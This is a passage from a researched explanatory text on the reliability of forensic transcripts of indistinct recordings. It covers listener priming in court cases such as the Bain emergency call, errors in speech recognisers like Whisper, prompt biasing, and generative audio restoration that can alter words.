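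Harrington (2026), in *Transcription in noise*, measured the same caution in 135 people without phonetics training. They transcribed short extracts from mock police interviews at three levels of added noise.

| Intelligibility | Words correct | Omissions as a share of errors | Substitutions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 84.4% | 57.2% | 34.4% |
| Moderate | 69.2% | 64.1% | 29.8% |
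| Poor | 49.4% | 73.1% | 22.8% |

These figures imply that people left words out roughly four times as often in the poor condition as in the fair one, and substituted wrong words roughly twice as often. One participant heard a man explain that he had never got to know the people who worked somewhere, and wrote "It's hard when you spend all day working". Human transcribers can therefore produce fluent inventions too, and leaving a word out does not mark it as unintelligible. Their advantage over Whisper in this respect is a matter of degree.

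### Whether to use software for drafts

Loakes recommends that people transcribe indistinct forensic recordings by a systematic method, without using speech recognition. Her reasons include accuracy, but also the lack of a verified transcript to check the output against in a real case. Results also changed with the software version and even the file format, in ways users could not predict, and companies disclose too little about their systems to explain why.

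Harrington agrees about poor-quality recordings, and told the House of Lords committee that AI currently has no place in transcribing them. She is more open to using it for police interviews, where the number of speakers is known, they mostly take turns, and the equipment is designed for recording speech. There, the software's draft would replace a clerk's summary, which may leave out something important. A clerk could correct a full draft faster than typing one from scratch, and the court would get the suspect's own words. The software would also treat the officer and the suspect alike, while clerks in research Harrington cites usually referred to interviewees as "defendants" or "offenders".

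A draft saves time only if it is accurate enough. Harrington cites an experiment by Gaur and colleagues (2016) in which people corrected transcripts with different numbers of errors. Once the WER reached about 30 percent, starting from scratch was faster, but people did not notice the problem until the WER reached about 45 percent. In Harrington's tests, Amazon's service always stayed below 30 percent and Google's never did. By that threshold, CrisperWhisper's drafts would easily be good enough for twelve of the thirteen men in the 2026 study, but not for Matthew. A clerk would not know in advance which kind of speaker was on a recording, because calculating the error rate requires the accurate transcript that the clerk is trying to produce.

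The 30 percent threshold also concerns time, not the safety of the result. In 2023, Harrington thought clerks would easily spot most of Amazon's errors because so many made no sense. The 2026 figures weaken that argument, since a quarter of the substitutions both made sense and sounded right. Reviewers also miss errors even when they have the recording. Harrington still told the committee that software might help transcribe interviews, but only by producing a first draft, under supervision and within a tested procedure.

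Automatic transcription would avoid loaded phrases such as "defendant remained silent" if the software wrote nothing after an unanswered question, as Harrington assumed in 2023 that it would. Whether it does depends on which recogniser the police choose. Whisper often writes stock phrases such as "okay" or "thank you" when nobody is speaking. English courts may draw conclusions from a suspect's failure to mention something in an interview that he later relies on in his defence. If a suspect says nothing when an officer puts an accusation to him, an invented "okay" would make him appear to agree.

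The main argument for using software to transcribe covert recordings is their length. Harrington told the committee that expert transcription of indistinct audio takes 60 to 100 times as long as the recording, so ten hours from a hidden device would take 600 to 1,000 hours of work. Often only a few passages matter, and a rough machine transcript could help investigators find them. Loakes noted in 2022 that Australian investigators sometimes used automatic transcription to summarise long recordings. The risk is that the software leaves out the passage investigators need, as Whisper left out all three men's speech in March 2023. A rough transcript can also influence officers who were only meant to search it. Harrington warned that some evidence-storage systems already produce transcripts at the click of a button, and that several British forces were exploring speech recognition for emergency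 calls and body-camera footage.

In a 2023 paper, Harrington accepts that recognisers might become useful for covert recordings if developers trained them on similar audio. In Chicago, training on police radio nearly halved the error rate compared with Whisper. But a recogniser with a lower error rate would not necessarily mark the speech it cannot recognise.

Much of the disagreement depends on what would replace the software. The experts Harrington describes begin with no information about the case, produce several drafts, usually involve a second transcriber and acknowledge when speech is unintelligible. Most recordings probably never reach such an expert, and a police officer who knows the case transcribes them instead. In one case, police believed that a recording captured people discussing quantities of drugs, but an independent expert who transcribed it found that they were talking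 about how much they could lift at the gym.

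## A disputed phrase in an emergency call, and how expectation meets machine guesses

The police in the gym case expected talk about drugs and heard it in a conversation about lifting weights. In New Zealand, a detective preparing for a murder retrial heard a confession in a man's breathing.

In 1994, David Bain called 111, New Zealand's emergency number, and said he had found his parents and siblings dead at the family home in Dunedin. A year later a jury convicted him of murdering all five, and he received a life sentence. The Privy Council in London quashed the convictions in 2007. That year, a detective reviewed the recording at a commercial sound studio and heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing.

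The transcript used at the first trial did not contain the phrase. Thomas Dempsey, the ambulance officer who took the call, had not heard it either. He listened again in 2007, knowing the alleged words, and heard "I shot the prick I shot", according to the Otago Daily Times' *Sounds on 111 call irrelevant*. He said he was "stunned that I hadn't heard the words previously".

The prosecution consulted Peter French and Philip Harrison, forensic speech scientists at the University of York. The transcript of a later hearing, the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *David Cullen Bain v The Queen* (2009), records their opinion that the sounds could be the disputed words but could equally be an out-breath that resembled them, and that it would be unsafe to put the words to a jury. French could not rule the words out, but said he would not have included them in a transcript. Bain's lawyer told the court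 that French was the only expert who had known the alleged words from the outset. Bronwen Innes, a linguist, found no evidence of words in the passage and thought most people would not hear the phrase unless they were expecting it.

Fraser and Kinoshita (2021), in *Injustice Arising from the Unnoticed Power of Priming*, write that experts on both sides agreed the phrase was inaccurate. This slightly overstates what the prosecution's experts said, but nobody with relevant training was prepared to support the phrase.

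### Three courts and four seconds of sound

The trial judge and the Court of Appeal both listened to the recording and would have let the jury hear it, without a transcript and with a warning about suggestion. According to the NZ Herald, the Court of Appeal found that a listener with prior knowledge could "undoubtedly" hear the sounds as an incriminating sentence. The court also acknowledged that apparently only the detective or the studio's staff had heard that sentence unprompted.

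The Court of Appeal also thought the experts had overlooked that random movements of the tongue and lips were unlikely to produce a sentence that made sense in context. Bain had given part of his phone number on an out-breath in the same call, so he sometimes spoke that way.

Both points carry some weight, but nobody had predicted the phrase before hearing the breath. The chance that a given breath will resemble "I shot the prick" is tiny, but the chance is much larger that some breath in a distressed call will loosely resemble some incriminating phrase, and a detective looking for evidence might notice any of them. A confession would also have been out of place in the conversation, since the sounds came after Bain had confirmed his street and just before the operator asked for his phone number.

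On 6 March 2009, the Supreme Court of New Zealand excluded the evidence in *Bain v R* (2009) and ordered the passage cut from the recording. The legal commentary *Sounds and unsoundness* (2009) explains that all five judges thought the risk of misleading the jury outweighed any value the sounds had, and that three also held the sounds irrelevant. The jury acquitted Bain on 5 June, according to RNZ's *Bain's 111 recording released* (2009).

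Price (2009), in *Breathless reporting?*, pointed out that every judge who had listened to the recording ruled it admissible, whereas the Supreme Court excluded it without listening. He wondered whether this weakened or strengthened the decision. The judges who listened already knew which words to listen for, so hearing them was poor evidence that Bain had said them.

### Listeners with and without the suggestion

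After the trial, the High Court released the recording, which allowed researchers to test what a jury might have heard. In *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011) randomly divided participants into two groups and gave them the evidence in stages. Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician who has worked on disputed recordings since the 1990s, reports in her summary of the results (2011) that almost none of the 190 participants heard the phrase before somebody suggested it.

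About 30 percent of the group given the suggestion then heard the phrase, and about half of those still heard it after learning that experts had rejected it. The other group first learned of the phrase from a full account of the case that included the experts' rejection and Bain's acquittal, but 14 percent of them heard it.

People who heard the phrase were more likely to judge the caller guilty. Hearing the phrase may have influenced their verdicts, but distrust of the caller could also have made them readier to hear a confession. Participants who had distrusted him before they knew of any allegation also tended to find him guilty.

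Fraser and Kinoshita tested the effect of the suggested words without the story. They gave 50 students, most of them from an introductory forensic linguistics course, a 15-second extract from the call to replay as often as they liked. The students listened first with no suggestion about the disputed passage, then with each of two suggested phrases. Half received "I shot the prick" first, and the other half received "I can't breathe" first. "I can't breathe" had been one expert's tentative reading, and it fits the sounds better, although Bain may have said something else or nothing.

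On the first listening, nobody heard "I shot the prick", about a third heard "I can't breathe", and 19 of the 50 (38 percent) heard no words. When the researchers suggested "I shot the prick", about half of each group accepted it. Only seven people (14 percent) still heard no words after the first suggestion, whichever it was, and only six after the second. The suggestions therefore changed which words people heard and also led many who had heard no words to believe there were some.

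Hearing the more plausible phrase first gave listeners little protection against the less plausible one. In the group that received "I can't breathe" first, 84 percent accepted it, yet about half accepted "I shot the prick" minutes later. In the other group, 36 percent had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, but only 16 percent held to it once the researchers suggested the confession. Courts sometimes give a jury two competing transcripts and expect it to choose the better one. On this evidence, the worse transcript can still lead some listeners to abandon the better one.

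The wording of the question probably made acceptance easier. The researchers told participants that "some people think they hear" the phrase and asked whether the caller "might have said" it. A person can answer yes to that without being convinced. But nearly all of those who accepted "I shot the prick" at the first suggestion also expressed confidence in what they had heard. All but one of them then changed their minds after the next suggestion.

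### The "pact" recording

The Bain jury never heard the disputed sounds, but a misleading transcript did reach the jury in an Australian murder trial that Fraser describes in *Forensic Transcription*. Someone else had already been convicted of the killing, and the defendant had made some kind of pact with the killer. He was guilty of murder if they had agreed to commit it together, but of a lesser crime if they had agreed only to conceal it. A detective transcribed a whispered passage on a covert recording as "at the start we made a pact", which suggested that the agreement came before the killing. The jury convicted the defendant of murder, and the judge sentenced him to thirty years in prison.

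Fraser examined the recording in 2011 and found that neither the individual speech sounds nor the rhythm and intonation supported the phrase. The phrase was the only direct evidence that the two men had made a pact, though the prosecution also had circumstantial evidence.

The trial had followed the usual safeguards. The judge confirmed that the detective had listened to the recording many times. The judge also consulted the defence, listened to the recording personally, and told the jurors that the recording was the evidence and the transcript only an aid. The defence objected to the transcript but could not offer a more plausible reading. This put the defence in a difficult position, because it may be impossible to tell what the speaker said in such a passage.

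By then the defendant had used up his appeals. Fraser wrote a report for an application to review the conviction, but the authorities rejected the application. They reasoned that her evidence would only have given the jurors another opinion, and that the jurors had been free to decide for themselves what the recording contained.

In *The power and persistence of contextual priming*, Fraser and Stevenson (2014) tested how free such a choice is. Without background information, no participants heard anything like the phrase until the researchers suggested it, and the suggestion then had a weak effect. When participants also heard a story resembling the case, a majority accepted the phrase, and many relied on it in judging whether the speaker was guilty. The phrase then seemed to confirm the story that had made it easier to hear.

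Fraser (2018), in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, invented the phrase "Adelaide bank account", which vaguely resembled some syllables elsewhere in the same covert recording. She played a one-minute excerpt to 76 native English speakers with normal hearing and asked them to write down what they heard. One wrote the full phrase and another 19 wrote "bank account".

Fraser then asked 37 of them to find "Adelaide bank account" in the excerpt. All 37 placed it in the expected section, and 25 said they definitely heard it. She asked the other 39 to find "at the start we made a pact", and 11 placed it where the detective had. The invented phrase, "Adelaide bank account", was more persuasive because it fitted the sounds better.

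The suggestion also affected a different part of the recording. Where the detective had heard "pact", only 2 of the 76 participants had written "bank" at first. Of the 30 who had been looking for the bank account and then transcribed the excerpt again, 11 wrote "bank" there. Several said that knowing the subject helped them hear more. One wrong phrase in a transcript can therefore lead a listener to make further errors in passages that the transcript got right or left blank.

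### Why careful listening does not remove the suggestion

People do not recognise indistinct speech from the sound alone. Their expectations help determine which words they hear, and they are aware only of the result. Jurors can therefore sincerely believe that they are relying on their own ears when the words came from the transcript. The instruction to use a transcript only as an aid does not prevent this, because it depends on jurors hearing the words first and then comparing them with the page.

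Fraser uses misheard song lyrics to show that willpower does not stop people from hearing words that have been suggested to them. The English comedian Peter Kay plays the line "just let me state for the record" and tells his audience that it is "just let me staple the vicar". The audience laughs because it hears Kay's version, although everyone knows the singer didn't sing it. In the same way, a juror who distrusts a police transcript may still hear its words in the recording.

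Replaying the recording does not help much either. Each replay contains the same sound, so it adds no independent evidence against a suggested phrase. A listener may catch a detail on the second or third attempt that she missed on the first, but after that, repetition mainly gives her practice at hearing the suggested words. An enhanced copy does not remove the problem if she hears it with the same transcript in front of her.

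Context often helps people hear accurately, so withholding all suggestions would not fully solve the problem. Someone who knows the names of a speaker's friends will recognise them in noise when a stranger cannot. But correct and incorrect suggestions feel the same to the listener. Investigators also hold information that may be wrong or inadmissible, and it can unintentionally influence the transcript.

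Jurors might judge a recording better than the participants in these experiments did because they know more about the case. They hear other evidence, listen to lawyers argue about the recording and deliberate together. None of the experiments reproduced a whole trial, and discussion might correct some errors. However, the participants had advantages that jurors usually lack. They knew they were taking part in a study of perception, and most heard the passage before anyone told them what it might contain. The 2014 experiment also suggests that knowing the story of a case can strengthen the effect.

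### Reviewing a machine's transcript

A speech recogniser's transcript can suggest words to a reviewer just as a detective's can. It may even be more persuasive, because many of its mistakes fit the sound well, like the plausible substitutions that Harrington and colleagues found. In that respect they are closer to "Adelaide bank account" than to the "pact" phrase. A reader may also assume that software has no stake in the case.

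In a pilot study that Harrington and her colleague Tompkinson presented at a conference in July 2026, participants checked machine-made transcripts of interview recordings. They did not consistently find the errors, although the sound quality was good. Fewer than half corrected wrongly transcribed place names and pronouns, which might put a suspect in a particular town or show who was there.

Harrington and her co-authors had a similar experience in their study of the thirteen men. They made their reference transcript by correcting the software's output. Each of the three linguists went through it in turn, and the first author then reviewed it several more times. They found that early rounds had missed several errors and concluded that extensive phonetic training had not necessarily protected them from priming. The study would have counted any errors left after the last round as correct words,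 so the software's true error rate may be a little higher than the published one.

Neither result proves that the transcripts changed what people heard. A reviewer can overlook a wrong pronoun because she is tired, reads faster than she listens, or trusts the software. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving one group the recording with a transcript containing the wrong word and another group the recording alone, then asking both what the speaker said. Harrington and colleagues call for more research on whether machine transcripts significantly prime listeners, and measuring the effect would require larger tests.

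Fraser's 2018 results suggest that the reviewer's task may matter too. All 37 people who looked for the invented phrase reported finding it, but of the 30 who then wrote out what they heard, 24 included it in full. Some doubts therefore appeared only when people had to write the words themselves. Correcting a machine's draft is closer to the first task, because the reviewer checks whether each printed phrase could match the sound.

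Some review procedures do not include listening to the recording. Harrington and colleagues note that users of Justice Transcribe, a British government tool that transcribes and summarises probation meetings, may check only the summary. They would then notice a misheard word that had shaped the summary only if it looked wrong on its own.

### Giving a recogniser the suggestion

Expectations can also pass from people to the software. Many recognisers accept text along with the audio, such as names, specialist terms or a description of the subject. Whisper places this text, called the initial prompt, before the decoder's own output, so it can change which words the decoder is likely to produce. *Whisper: Courtside Edition* (2026) explains that Whisper uses only the last 224 or so tokens of the prompt, and that later tokens have more influence. The order in which an officer lists the names in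 a case could therefore affect the transcript.

A prompt can make Whisper's transcripts more accurate. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) compared several prompts on recordings of people speaking English as a second language. With the prompt "include filler words um uh", Whisper transcribed 41 percent of filler words instead of 2.5 percent, and one speaker's error rate fell from 23.8 to 3.3 percent. But another prompt led Whisper to insert "and they are not going to pick the right suitcase" into a different speaker's transcript. The speaker had not said this, and the words did not appear when Whisper ran without a prompt.

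Other experiments found that prompts had little effect. *PROFASR-BENCH* (2025) gave a small version of Whisper several kinds of prompt, including a description of the speaker, the wrong professional field and even the correct transcript. Without a prompt, the word error rate was 9.98 percent, and none of the prompts changed it much. *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context* (2026) found no detectable effect in a collection of oral-history recordings, using a method fixed in advance.

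These results suggest that a few words in a prompt do not usually transform a transcript. A prompt could still change one important word, which would barely affect the word error rate. It could also correct some words and introduce errors in an equal number of others, leaving the average unchanged.

Contextual biasing is a more direct method. The recogniser compares the audio with a list of words as it works and favours words on the list. Huber and Waibel (2026), in *How to Recognize New Words*, found that two such methods reduced errors on listed words by up to 88 percent and left most other words unaffected. That would be valuable in casework, where names are important and hard to transcribe. Huber and Waibel also tested speech recognisers built on large language models, which take the words in a written prompt instead. Their results depended on the order of the words and on how many irrelevant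 ones the prompt contained.

Engineers have long known that a word list can lead a speech recogniser to write listed words that nobody said. They call this over-biasing and usually train or adjust their systems to limit it. The risk depends on what is on the list. *BaLEEN* (2026) reports that one design improved keyword recognition by 11 percent, but only when every word on the list occurred in the audio, a condition that real users can rarely meet. An investigator's list is likely to contain the words that police suspect were spoken, and the dispute may be about whether anyone said them.

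*Context Biasing for Pronunciation-Orthography Mismatch in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) shows how strong the effect can be with an unfamiliar name. A recogniser wrote "Lottia" as "Lodea" in one recording and "Latia" in another. When the researchers added another entry to the list and ran the recogniser again, it mostly wrote that entry. They propose letting users correct important words while the software is running, so that it gets those words right when they recur. If an officer wrongly corrected "gum" to "gun" early in a recording, the same feature could repeat the mistake through the rest of the transcript.

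*HearInContext* (2026) comes closest to a priming experiment for machines. It presents the same audio with no written context and with three kinds of context: one that hints at the right word without containing it, one that includes the word, and one on an unrelated subject. Because the audio stays the same, any difference in the output must come from the context or from randomness in the software. However, the benchmark consists of conversations with an AI assistant. None of these experiments gave a recogniser a police case summary, so it is unknown how often one would change a disputed word.

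A prompt can also hide the origin of an error. If a detective tells a colleague to listen for a gun, the colleague can describe that conversation in court, but if the detective types the same information into a transcription tool, the transcript may not record it. A reader would then have no reason to suspect that the word "gun" came partly from the case file.

### Counting one expectation twice

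Suppose a speaker in a noisy recording said either "gun" or "gum". The rest of the conversation makes "gum" four times as likely as "gun", so the odds for "gun" are 1 to 4 and its probability is 0.20. A transcription tool then writes "gun". How much should this change a reviewer's opinion?

That depends on how often the tool would write "gun" in each case. Suppose that in audio this poor, and with "firearm" in its prompt, it writes "gun" 90 percent of the time when the speaker said "gun" and 80 percent of the time when the speaker said "gum". The output is then only 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, times as likely if the speaker said "gun" as if the speaker said "gum". Multiplying the odds of 0.25 by 1.125 gives 0.281, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.22. The transcript should barely change the reviewer's estimate, because the tool would probably have written "gun" either way.

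Suppose the reviewer has read that the tool is 95 percent accurate and applies that figure to this word. She assumes that it writes "gun" 95 percent of the time when the speaker said "gun" and 5 percent of the time when the speaker said "gum". Her multiplier is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 4.75, which is a probability of 0.83.

The 95 percent figure may be correct as an average over clear and noisy speech, but the tool would be right only 34 percent of the time on this pair of words in this recording (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.20). The reviewer has mistaken the tool's bias toward "gun" for evidence from the sound.

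If her original odds already reflected the case file and an officer had also put the file into the tool's prompt, she has counted it twice, once in those odds and again through the transcript, where it looked like independent support.

Listening to the recording may not correct the error. Suppose the sound fits "gum" twice as well as "gun". A reviewer who listens before reading the transcript starts with a 0.20 probability that the word is "gun" and should end at 0.11. A reviewer who reads the transcript first starts at 0.83 and ends at 0.70, so she believes she hears "gun" even though the sound favours "gum". Some review procedures therefore withhold the machine transcript from the first listener.

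More reviewers help only if they have not been given the same suggestion. If a supervisor and a prosecutor both read "gun" before listening, their agreement with the first reviewer might add little evidence. The ambulance officer's agreement with the detective in the Bain case was of this kind.

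## Enhanced and restored audio

The documentary *The Case of: JonBenét Ramsey* (2016) revisits the unsolved 1996 murder of a six-year-old American girl. In one scene, investigators enhance noises from the end of the emergency call that reported her missing and appear to discover four spoken phrases, which the film presents as evidence against her family. According to Fraser's article in The Conversation, however, there is good evidence that police came up with the phrases in the 1990s while listening to a cassette copy of the call, and the noises are probably the sound of the operator typing.

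In *How 'Enhanced' Forensic Audio Is Evaluated in Criminal Trials*, Fraser describes testing the clip on 78 people. Half heard the film's original version and half heard the enhanced one, as often as they liked and with no information about it. Nobody in either group heard anything like the four phrases, and only a quarter heard any speech. After Fraser suggested the phrases, 63 percent of the group with the enhanced clip heard at least one of them, compared with 24 percent of the other group. Listeners to the enhanced clip were also more likely to hear a phrase clearly. The enhancement made the phrases easier to believe once somebody had suggested them, although it had not revealed them.

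In 2020, Conor Clements, a student of Loakes, ran a follow-up in which 182 people heard only the enhanced clip. Clements writes in *Research Report* that a majority of those given the film's phrases accepted three of the four. He then told some participants that they were about to hear an enhanced version, but played the same clip again. Their acceptance of the false phrases rose, and it rose even more among people who listened again without being told anything new. Repetition cannot explain Fraser's result, because each of her groups heard only one version. But jurors who hear the original and then the enhanced copy may credit the enhancement with an effect that comes partly from listening twice. Clements's participants with training in linguistics were no less susceptible, and on average they were more confident in the false phrases.

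### Sounding clearer and being intelligible

"Clearer" can mean that a recording has less noise or that listeners can make out more of the words. Fraser distinguished between the two using a short recording whose true content she knew. Sixty people heard it with and without enhancement, and 62 percent thought the enhanced version was clearer. She then gave each version to 30 of them to transcribe.

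The only word that many people got right was "fish", which 15 people heard in the enhanced version and 7 in the original. Nothing else in anyone's transcript resembled what the speaker had said. Fraser concludes that the enhancement did not make the speech more intelligible, though it may have helped with that one word. It also made people more willing to guess. While 53 percent said the original was unintelligible, which was close to the truth, only 20 percent said so of the enhanced version.

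Fraser (2020), in *Enhancing Forensic Audio*, explains that conventional enhancement often disappoints because filters work best when the noise is easy to separate from the speech, and people can usually understand such recordings anyway. In an indistinct recording, the main problem is too little usable speech. Suppose a caller beside a busy road says, "It was quite a sight." The sounds "s" and "f" are both hisses that differ mainly at high frequencies, and an ordinary telephone line carries little above 3,400 hertz. A filter can reduce the traffic rumble and make the call more pleasant to hear, but it cannot restore the part of the hiss that the line never carried, so a listener may still be unable to tell "sight" from "fight".

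### When the judge listens

Australian courts can admit an enhanced recording as a "copy" of the original. If the two sides disagree, the judge may personally compare the versions at a voir dire, a hearing without the jury. The jurors then use the enhanced version if it sounds clearer to them. An influential 2002 ruling likened enhancement to using a magnifying glass.

In one trial, an expert warned that the apparent clarity of an enhanced covert recording could mislead. The judge listened to the enhanced version, found it clearer than the original and admitted it. Fraser later played a short section of both versions to people who knew nothing about the case. They made out at most a few scattered words in either version, and no two people heard the same ones. When she told them the context, some heard more, but they still disagreed with one another and with the police transcript.

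Fraser also studied a judge's decision at a voir dire, using audio from a trial. She concluded that the prosecution's transcript must have influenced the judge far more than he realised. A judge who has read the transcript cannot tell by listening whether the enhancement helped or only made the transcript more convincing, though neither experiment proves that the judge in Fraser's study heard the wrong words.

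Another Australian judge refused to reopen a conviction despite expert evidence that a transcript was wrong, but said "enhanced listening technology" might have persuaded him. Fraser replied that no technology could do what he had in mind. Generative restoration now looks as if it can, since it turns very noisy recordings into clean, fluent speech.

### How a restorer replaces the recorded sound

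A spectral filter estimates how much of the sound at each moment and frequency is speech and turns down the rest. Predictive neural networks can do the same or estimate the clean sound directly. When noise has buried a word, the result is often muffled, broken or still noisy, so a listener can at least tell that something is missing. *Grounded Decoding* describes these methods as closely tied to the recording but prone to leaving noise behind or suppressing weak speech.

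A generative restorer usually works in three steps. It first converts the noisy recording into a compact description, which may be a spectrogram (the strength of each frequency band over time) or a series of tokens from an audio codec (numbered units from a limited set that represent sound). A generative model then predicts the description of a clean recording. Finally, a program called a decoder or vocoder synthesises audio from the predicted description. The output is therefore new sound throughout, even where the original was clear.

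*AuraSE* (Shen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) groups these models into three families. Language models generate the clean tokens one after another, much as Whisper's decoder generates text. Masked models fill in and revise tokens over several passes. Diffusion and flow-matching models start with random numbers and gradually turn them into clean speech.

AuraSE uses flow matching. In training, its network receives the noisy recording and a mixture of random numbers z and a clean spectrogram x₁. Apart from a small constant, the mixture is xₜ = (1 − t)z + t·x₁, where t runs from 0 (all random) to 1 (all speech). The network is trained to predict the direction from the random numbers to the speech, x₁ − z, by minimizing the squared error. To restore a recording, AuraSE starts from fresh random numbers and takes ten steps, each in the direction the network predicts.

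Suppose one value in the phone call's spectrogram is the strength of the hiss at the start of the last word. It should be 10 for "sight" and 0 for "fight", and the recording leaves the two equally likely. At first, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 5, a blur of the two sounds. But after each step, the current value makes one answer more likely. In an ideal system, a random starting value above zero ends at 10 and one below zero ends at 0, so the listener hears a crisp "s" or a crisp "f" depending on that random value. If the rest of the call made "fight" four times as likely as "sight", 80 percent of the starting values would lead to "fight".

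A real restorer sets many such values together, so the whole word sounds consistent. Its settings also affect the result. Shen and colleagues restored 300 recordings with eight combinations of settings, and no combination was best for more than 18.3 percent of them. Choosing the best of the eight for each recording reduced the word error rate from 8.8 to 5.9 percent. This choice required the clean recordings and the correct transcripts, which nobody has for a disputed covert recording.

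### Better sound, different words

The *PASE* study, by Rong and colleagues, introduced the distinction between linguistic and acoustic hallucination and measured how often restoration changes words. They added noise to speech from audiobooks, and echo in about half the cases. They then ran 1,000 of these recordings through several systems and had a speech recogniser transcribe the results. The quality score in the table comes from UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate a recording. Voice similarity is 1 when the voice matches the clean recording exactly.

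| Recording or system | Method | Quality score | WER | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | None | 3.26 | 2.60% | 1.00 |
| Noisy recording | None | 1.44 | 14.35% | 0.77 |
| TF-GridNet | Predictive | 2.62 | 9.93% | 0.80 |
| StoRM | Diffusion | 2.55 | 45.94% | 0.63 |
| FlowSE | Flow matching | 1.74 | 30.13% | 0.57 |
| LLaSE-G1 | Language model | 3.17 | 36.58% | 0.42 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | Commercial, generative | 4.09 | 21.32% | 0.60 |
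| PASE | Generative | 3.09 | 7.49% | 0.80 |

Adobe's tool had the highest quality score, above even the clean recordings, perhaps partly because UTMOS, the scoring model, seems to give higher scores to speech without echo. But the speech recogniser made about 50% more errors on Adobe's output than on the untreated noisy recordings. StoRM more than tripled the errors compared with the untreated recordings.

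The ranking may not hold in other tests, because Rong and colleagues were comparing their own system with others, and the public version of FlowSE was trained on less data than the version its developers had reported on. Results also depend on the type of damage. In Shen and colleagues' tests, StoRM's WER was 9.8 percent on noisy recordings without echo and 27.6 percent on noisy recordings with echo. AuraSE's final version had the lowest WER in both conditions, at 7.0 and 8.2 percent, compared with 9.0 and 10.8 percent for the untreated recordings.

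In 2020, Fraser's view was that no general technique had been shown to make indistinct speech more intelligible. PASE and AuraSE complicate that view because they make noisy speech easier for software to transcribe correctly, at least in tests that mostly used prepared English speech. Neither study measured whether people understood more words.

The URGENT challenges, competitions for systems that repair many kinds of damaged speech, provide evidence in more languages. *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a purely generative entry came first on all three automatic quality scores and in listeners' ratings of English, but finished thirteenth overall. A speech recogniser got only 67.9 percent of the characters right from that entry's output, compared with 73.4 percent from the untreated recordings and 79.8 percent from the output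 of the overall winner, a predictive system.

Most of its losses were in Chinese and Japanese. Character accuracy fell from 69.3 to 20.1 percent in Chinese and from 74.5 to 36.8 percent in Japanese, but only from 70.3 to 68.0 percent in English. The training data contained no Japanese, and the output for very noisy Japanese recordings sometimes resembled English or another European language. Missing training data cannot fully explain the losses, however, because the training data included Chinese.

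### Why quality ratings miss the changes

Listeners in the URGENT tests rated the overall quality of each restored clip without hearing the original. By that standard, a clip in which the restorer turned "sight" into a natural-sounding "fight" deserves the same rating as a correct one. UTMOS and similar programs estimate these ratings from the restored audio alone, so their scores don't reflect such errors either. Because realism and accuracy conflict, as described earlier, a developer who tunes a restorer for higher ratings may make the words less reliable.

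Sach, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing*, found that human ratings could be badly misleading. Listeners gave the generative entry's Chinese output 3.33 out of 5, the second-highest score among the 13 systems listed, although the recogniser transcribed only a fifth of its characters correctly. Some raters may not have known Chinese well, because the organisers recruited them online without checking that they were native speakers. In the first round, the organisers rejected more than half of the Chinese listening tests as unreliable. Sach and colleagues recommend native listeners, but say ratings also need a separate check on the speech sounds.

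Training can improve a system's sound quality while making its words less accurate. Shen and colleagues trained AuraSE further with a reward that gave 40 percent of its weight to sound quality and the rest to preserving the words, meaning and voice. Existing training methods raised the quality score, but they also raised the word error rate from 8.8 percent to between 9 and 12 percent. Shen and colleagues' own method raised the quality score and lowered the word error rate to 7.6 percent.

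### Comparing words and speech sounds

Researchers can detect changed words by running a recogniser on the restored audio and comparing its transcript with the correct one. But the recogniser also relies on learned expectations about speech, so it may write the expected word even when the restorer has altered a sound in it.

Levenshtein phone similarity compares the speech sounds in a clean recording with those in the restored version. A program converts both into sequences of sounds and counts the changes needed to turn one sequence into the other. "It was quite a sight" has about 13 sounds. If one of them changes and the sentence becomes "It was quite a fight", the similarity is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92.

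The two methods can disagree. The generative URGENT entry had higher phone similarity than the untreated recordings (0.58 versus 0.49) but lower character accuracy. The winner's phone similarity was much higher, at 0.73. Noise presumably causes the program that identifies the sounds to make mistakes, so an untreated recording can score badly even though none of the speaker's words have changed.

Both methods need a clean recording or a correct transcript, so neither works on a disputed covert recording. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) tests a substitute, the restorer's confidence in the tokens it chose. In one example, a restorer added meaningless sounds during silence, yet the result had a respectable UTMOS quality score of 4.01. Confidence tracked most measures that use a clean recording better than other scores that don't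 need one, but not word accuracy, which matters most for a transcript.

An examiner could also restore the same recording several times, starting from different random numbers. If some versions said "sight" and others "fight", the restored audio could not show which word the caller used. If every version said "fight", that might reflect the recording or only the model's strong bias toward that word.

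### Keeping restored speech close to the original

PASE reduces errors by starting from a better model of speech, WavLM, which was trained to predict hidden stretches of speech from the sound around them. Rong and colleagues made two copies of WavLM. They gave one copy clean recordings and trained the other to produce the same internal representation from noisy versions. The vocoder then combines the second copy's last layer, which mostly represents the speech sounds, with its first layer, which retains more of the speaker's voice. Adding the first layer raised voice similarity from 0.57 to 0.80 and left the WER almost unchanged.

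Without WavLM's earlier learning, the same network had a WER of 38.6 percent. A good prior therefore prevents many errors, but it also means that PASE's success depends partly on predicting missing speech from context, which is risky when a speaker has said something unusual. In later work, *UniPASE* (Rong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends PASE to faults such as clipping and lost data, and *StuPASE* (Rong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) aims for studio-quality sound.

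Other developers combine generative and predictive methods. *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such hybrids dominated the top places in the latest competition. One of them, *GAP-URGENet* (2026), runs a generative and a predictive branch side by side and merges their output, so that the predictive branch can preserve details of the recorded signal. This probably helps most where some of the speech is still audible, because the predictive branch has little to preserve when noise completely masks a word.

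AuraSE gives its restorer a transcript as well as the sound. On the 300 test recordings, the word error rate was 9.9 percent for the untreated audio and 12.5 percent after restoration without a transcript. It fell to 8.8 percent when the restorer was given a transcript that Whisper had made from the noisy recording, and to 7.7 percent with the correct transcript. The text evidently affects which sounds the restorer produces.

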